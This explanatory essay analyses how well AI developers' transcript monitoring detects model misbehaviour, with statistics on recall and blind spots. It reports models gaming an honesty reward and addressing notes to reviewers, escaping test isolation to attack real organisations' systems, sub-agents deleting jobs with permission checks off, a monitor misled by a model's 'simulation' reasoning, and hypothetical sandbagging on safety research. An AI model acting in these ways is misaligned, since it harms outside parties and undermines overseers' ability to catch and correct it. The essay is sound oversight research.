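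A small test would give only an imprecise estimate of the second stage's recall. If the stage received five seeded transcripts and kept four, the 95% interval for its recall would run from 28% to 99%. If the first monitor caught 90%, the pipeline's recall could then be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. Measuring the second stage's recall to within five percentage points would take about 250 seeded transcripts.

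These figures also depend on the model doing nothing to avoid detection. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that one of its researchers found ways past Anthropic's monitors, though METR thought current models would find them very hard to use.

### Flags that people dismissed

Anthropic also reviews its training environments, the tasks on which it trains its models, and the transcripts they produce. In February 2026 its researchers noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding many caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments before resuming. Review worked well here because the behaviour was frequent and the company could undo its effects.

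By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than people could check them. It froze changes for about a month from April and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from broken tasks to rewards a model could earn by cheating. Some flawed environments had stayed in use too long because human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms.

Workload and loose criteria for dismissing a flag seem plausible explanations for the reviewers' mistakes. Rarity is an unlikely one, since more than one environment in ten had a problem. Anthropic is tightening the criteria but gives no figure for how often reviewers were wrong.

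Anthropic had already admitted in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) that its checks had found many faulty environments but missed some, and that it had not quantified how effective the checks were.

### OpenAI's thousand alerts

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from monitoring its internal agents. In tens of millions of runs, its monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity.

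The monitor read all 10 million runs and raised no top-level alerts, so the uncertainty about these runs is how many serious cases it failed to recognise. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the rate of top-level alerts, but it accounts only for chance in sampling. If M runs deserved a top-level alert and the monitor recognises each with probability r, the chance that it raises no alert is (1 − r)^M. The table shows the largest M for which this chance is at least 5%.

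| Monitor's recall | Serious cases that could have gone unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

The number of runs doesn't appear in the formula, so a monitor with 50% recall that raised no alert in 100 million runs could also have missed four cases. The table also assumes that misses are unrelated. If the monitor's instructions overlook some kind of harm, its recall for that kind may be close to zero, and it could have missed any number of cases.

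OpenAI's evidence about its monitor's recall is that the monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Capture-recapture has the same weakness, because two reviewers who miss the same cases appear to have found everything. Even if employees had flagged 20 transcripts and the monitor had caught all 20, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would extend down to 83%, and would apply only to the kinds of cases employees notice.

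### The search that another company's incident prompted

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began reviewing its own evaluation transcripts two days later, according to Rep. Casar's office. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

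All three incidents happened in exercises where models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. The models also ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped after identifying them as real.

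The search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, recorded the attacks. A random sample of 1,000 would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six.

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a batch. Staff discovered this in August while assembling transcripts for METR to investigate. The batch contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it failed to abort its task.

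This transcript was never on the list to read, so no reader had wrongly judged it harmless. METR's request happened to have the same effect as an auditor checking the accounts against a second source.

The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The fourth dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office argued that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's account of its monitoring partly supports this. The company had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts, and it names third-party evaluations as the largest gap in its monitoring.

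The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) notes that legal duties to report serious incidents begin when a company knows about them. A developer that never searches its old logs may therefore have less to report than one that does, which could discourage searches that are already expensive.

### What a search of 481 million transcripts can show

After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs, and logs from sub-agents (agents started by another agent). A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, identifying the four known incidents again and finding no others of similar or worse severity.

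People could not have read all 9.2 million flagged transcripts. At 20 minutes each, the limit in the hospital trigger tool, reading them would take about 3 million hours.

The search found all four incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. The result is compatible with a recall as low as 40%, and a search with that recall would have an 8% chance of missing all of another five incidents. The test was also easy because Anthropic already knew what these four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

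The first stage could create a more serious blind spot, because it would have removed a harmful run before Claude could review it if the transcript contained no web address or similar trace. The search also looked for only one kind of event, so an agent that quietly sabotaged a research project without using the internet would not have met its criteria.

The size of the search is little help in estimating how often models attack outside systems. Seven harmful runs in 481 million is one in 69 million, about 3,000 times lower than the rate in the first search. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts in which such an attack was unlikely.

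The rate can be much higher in some tests. ai.rud.is describes one by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times in late July with several models that it had deliberately given internet access. A model acted against real targets without authorisation in ten runs (8%). At that rate, reading about 35 random transcripts gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, so a reviewer who knew which test to examine would hardly need a monitor.

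The large search also did not rule out milder cases. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around data access restrictions. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considered them much less severe than the earlier incidents and found minimal real-world impact.

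### When the model's reasoning misled the reader

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Its new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, caught two incidents but missed the one that worried the company most, which involved Mythos 5. In that incident, the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the model's actions as doing no real harm.

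Three cases are too few to estimate recall, since catching two of them gives a 95% interval of 9% to 99%. The reason for the miss is more informative. A model's written reasoning can show what it is going to do, but it can also include justifications for causing harm. A monitor that accepts those justifications will tend to miss the harmful cases that contain them, and using the same monitor to read more transcripts won't help.

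The large search did find the Mythos 5 incident, probably in part because it started from physical traces of internet access, which were present regardless of what the model wrote about them.

In July, Anthropic's researchers wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September they had concluded that its reasoning was biased towards this belief despite considerable evidence against it. They said they should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had written.

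They changed their minds partly because of experiments in which they edited the evidence in a transcript and reran the model from that point. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, which saw each tool result without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

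In the original transcript, the internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, but in most reruns it kept attacking. A transcript records only one of the things a model might have done, so good behaviour in it may be luck.

### Contractors without filters

Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 contractors talked with Claude or rated its answers while its filters for biological weapons were off. Only their employers had vetted them. The contractors produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of flags, so a count of flags for this period would have shown none from these contractors, however many dangerous requests they had made.

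Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. The Next Web reports that it used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message a person had sent, and that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. After the company set aside deliberate tests of the model's safeguards, 62 transcripts remained, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

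The detailed account by ai.rud.is mentions no check of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 passed as harmless. Even if reviewers had read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found no harm, there could still have been about 133,000 harmful ones. To rule out more than 100, they would have had to read about 4 million without finding harm. A more practical check would be to seed the log with dangerous requests and count how many the monitor caught.

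Anthropic's main argument is that a contractor would need sustained help over weeks to get much closer to a biological weapon. This makes the search more convincing, because the monitor has many chances to flag the same person. A monitor that catches only 10% of harmful exchanges would have a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one of 50 from the same contractor, if its misses were independent of each other.

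However, the misses would be related if the contractor disguised every request in the same way. The search also covered people's messages but not Claude's replies, so it could have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous answer. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. The search is therefore good evidence against prolonged, open misuse but weaker evidence against carefully hidden misuse.

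### The agent that nobody logged

In another case, described on ai.rud.is, there was no transcript to search because Anthropic did not log the AI use of the employee involved. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. The sub-agents were also outside the monitoring system, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

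People found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record that could confirm this. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks, but its offline monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

This way of finding harm works only if the damage is obvious. If one in ten mistakes by unlogged agents does damage that somebody notices and traces back to an agent, then the first mistake discovered will on average be the tenth, by the same arithmetic as for sampling. An agent that copied a file it should not have read, or slightly altered a result, might leave no noticeable trace.

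### Worse work that no single transcript reveals

Some harm can escape review even when the log is complete and people read all of it. Anthropic's April risk update lists ways a misaligned model could do serious damage, and the first is "diffuse sandbagging", a broad pattern of deliberately poor work on safety research.

Suppose a developer gives a model matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. The model completes 10% of the graded items in the tasks described as safety research and 16% in the others, and never writes that it is holding back.

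Reading individual transcripts would rarely expose the problem, because the model fails on most items under either description. It would fail to complete about 90 of 100 items described as safety research and about 84 of 100 described as capabilities research. The description therefore accounts for only about six of the 90 failures, and a reader cannot reliably tell which six.

The gap is visible only across many tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16% to 10%, a developer would need about 490 independent items under each description, and more if several items came from the same task. Detecting a fall from 16% to 15% would take about 20,500 under each.

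Comparing tasks in the ordinary log would be less reliable, because real safety tasks may be harder than real capabilities tasks. The matched test avoids this problem by changing only the task's description. But a developer has to suspect a particular difference before designing such a test.

### How outsiders judge the evidence

GovAI concludes that the two companies haven't published enough for outsiders to assess the overall effectiveness of either one's monitoring. It makes five recommendations about what companies should report. The first is the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, which Anthropic partly provides in its table of sampling rates. The second is the share of seeded attack transcripts that the monitoring system sends to human review. This would fill a gap, because Anthropic gives figures only for the first stage, but it wouldn't show whether the reviewers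 recognised those transcripts as harmful.

Companies also choose which failures to describe. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, who had expected mistakes at least as bad, found the August report moderately reassuring, provided Anthropic had not silently left out the worst ones.

A log review that finds no misbehaviour is weaker evidence if the model could be hiding it, so its value depends partly on a separate judgement about what the model can do. Anthropic acknowledged in April that a misaligned model might act only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months. It considered this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, because it thought they could not reliably hide misaligned goals across so much use. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which was much more capable.

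METR reached a similar view when it examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

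Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were judging the company's description of its evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

METR's separate investigation of the four cybersecurity incidents has a stronger basis because Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from outside the incident period and to let its employees share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend it.

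Reviewers would also learn less from transcripts if models wrote down less of their reasoning. Anthropic already cautions that a model's written reasoning doesn't always include all of its thinking.

The model's reasoning helped Anthropic discover what had gone wrong in the Mythos 5 incident, even though the company's monitor had missed the incident because it treated that reasoning as true. When the model saw signs that it was on the real internet, it wrote that its next step would work whether or not the environment was simulated. Without such passages, reviewers would still have a record of the attack, but much less evidence of whether the model had made an honest mistake.
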